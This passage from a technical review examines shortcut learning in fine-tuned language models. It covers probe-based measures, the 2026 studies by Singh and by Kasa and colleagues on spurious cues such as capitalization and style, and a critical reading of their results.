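| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

The ratio is the best of the three predictors for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For RoBERTa, the ease of the shortcut alone predicts almost as well. For T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder, the ease of the general cue predicts better than the ratio. The 20 tasks all come from three grammatical rules, so they are not independent tests.

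Lovering and colleagues found that probe accuracy didn't predict which feature the model relied on. The correlations cover only pairs in which the model could learn both features with at least 90% accuracy.

The result is less surprising than it may sound, because Lovering and colleagues measured description length without freezing the model. Description length therefore reflects how quickly the whole network learns a feature during fine-tuning, and it predicts which feature the network adopts when fine-tuned. Part of this link also comes from the experiment's design, because the general cue is measured on the same two kinds of sentence that the model has to tell apart in the final test. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal relationship. They suggest testing for one by first making a feature easier to learn, for example by training on parsing, and then checking whether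 the model relies on it more.

The rule offers an explanation for the HANS results. Probes can recover who did what from BERT's representations, but shared words are probably much easier to detect. Only about 10% of the MNLI training pairs with full word overlap contradict the shortcut.

But more separating examples don't always help. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, two-layer transformers generalised better as the shortcut fitted more of the training data. The proposed explanation is that a network learns a very reliable shortcut quickly, and the few examples that contradict it then account for most of the remaining error. The improvement appeared on artificial number tasks, and only in networks with enough capacity.

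### Shortcuts that point the same way as the label

Two studies from 2026 tested shortcuts in more ordinary text. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small decoders, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the training examples, Singh put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Raising that share from 0% to 99% lowered Llama's score on unaltered reviews from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%.

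Here a score near 50% does indicate a shortcut, because the test removes the cue instead of reversing it. The SST-2 reviews are already in lower case, so a classifier that used only capitalization would label them all positive and be right about half the time.

In a second set of runs, with the shortcut again at 99%, Llama scored 69.6%. Those runs used 10,000 training examples, while the first set apparently used 2,000. The larger training set would contain about 50 lower-case negative reviews that contradict the shortcut, compared with about ten in the smaller one, which may explain the difference in scores.

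Singh trained one linear probe for the label and another for the shortcut, and measured how closely their weight vectors align:

overlap = |w_label · w_shortcut| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_shortcut‖)

An overlap of 0 means the two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they lie on the same line. The idea is that a shortcut does harm when the model represents it along the same direction as the label. Singh then added a penalty for this alignment to the training loss. The table shows accuracy when the shortcut doesn't help, after training with the shortcut at 99%. In the speaker task, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

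| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Word overlap in MNLI | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Word overlap in MNLI | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 |

Probes could read the speaker label almost perfectly, but the overlap between the label's direction and the sentiment direction was below 0.01 at the end of training, compared with 0.23 to 0.28 for capitals. Singh concludes that the penalty helps when the directions overlap, and that a shortcut isn't harmful just because it can be read from the vectors.

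The diagnosis is less believable than the accuracy drops, which match what the earlier studies would predict. The penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases and lowered it by exactly 0.2 in the other two, which would be a remarkable coincidence in separate training runs. The figures also come from one random seed. In Singh's plots of the later layers, the overlap is roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for MNLI and 0.08 to 0.15 for the speaker label, so it doesn't explain why the penalty helped only with MNLI. The penalty also used a balanced set of labelled examples, which ordinary training didn't get, to find the two directions.

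### The same backbone with different ways of choosing a label

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) examined whether the way a classifier chooses its label affects its use of shortcuts. A discriminative classifier, such as BERT with a head, estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative one estimates the probability of the text given each label and picks the label that makes the text most probable. Some researchers had suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to account for the whole text.

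Kasa and colleagues found the opposite. They rewrote film reviews so that positive ones mostly used Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly imitated Shakespeare. They then looked at the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and style. With styles matching labels in 90% of the training data, it was about 0.27 for BERT and near zero for a generative GPT-2. The two had similar overall accuracy, around 0.90. (That figure must come from text in which style still mostly matched the label. With four equal groups, one group at zero would limit the average to 0.75.)

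BERT and GPT-2 differ in many ways besides how they choose a label. Only the experiments on artificial numerical data compare closely matched networks, and the generative version did worse there too.

The second text task, detecting toxic comments, gives more direct evidence about the backbone. The groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, such as Muslim or female. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of networks trained from scratch with that of pre-trained networks of about the same size.

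| Classifier | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with a head | 0.422 | 0.448 |
| Encoder that fills in a masked label | 0.442 | 0.500 |
| GPT-2 that writes the label after the text | 0.540 | 0.406 |
| GPT-2 that compares the text's probability under each label | 0.367 | 0.328 |

Pre-training slightly raised the worst-group accuracy of the two encoders and lowered that of both GPT-2 versions, so with 269,000 training comments it did not consistently protect against this shortcut. How the label was chosen mattered more for GPT-2, where networks of the same design had worst-group accuracies of 0.540 and 0.367 depending on the method. These results come from single runs, and the smallest groups may contain few comments.

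Kasa and colleagues also report a worst-group accuracy of zero for their smallest generative GPT-2, but a shortcut probably isn't the reason. The model has the same accuracy (0.886) and F1 (0.833) as a small masked-label encoder. A classifier that labels every comment harmless would get these scores if 88.6% of the comments were harmless.

### What a shortcut says about the backbone

A classifier that follows a shortcut may still have a backbone that contains the general cue. In the experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, models that followed "the" or title-style capitals had learned the linguistic feature when no shortcut was available. RoBERTa-base could follow an irregular verb instead of capitals when as few as 10 of its 10,000 training examples separated the two cues, while the models pre-trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. Ten sentences are too few to teach irregular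 verbs. The other 9,990 could have helped, but the models with less pre-training data saw those too, so the difference probably comes from pre-training.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still represent the general cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied networks that seemed to recognise objects by their backgrounds. Retraining only the last linear layer, on a small set of pictures where the background no longer predicted the label, made the networks rely on the objects instead. The other layers did not change, so they must already have represented the objects well enough to classify them. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that such retraining works mainly by reducing the weights on the units that encode the shortcut.

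These results show that the failure is in the head, but not where the general cue came from, because the whole network was first trained on the labelled data. Freezing the pre-trained backbone avoids this problem and may also reduce reliance on shortcuts. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, removing a shortcut changed 11% of the labels predicted by a fully fine-tuned Qwen, which is a decoder. It changed none of the labels when only the head had been trained.

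Prompts offer a similar test for decoders, because examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with examples in which two features always predicted the same label. On MNLI, the original version tended to use surface features such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The further training had changed which feature the model used by default, though that training may have included similar tasks.

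The failures in argument mining also leave open whether the backbone lacks the general cue or has it but doesn't use it. A researcher could add a few dozen training sentences that mention plastic but contain no argument, along with arguments on other subjects that use the should-because pattern, and test the classifier on another dataset with the same definition of an argument. If this improved transfer for a pre-trained encoder but not for a re-initialised one, the backbone probably had useful knowledge that the classifier didn't need to fit the original labels. If it helped neither, the cue might be missing, or too hard to learn from so few examples.
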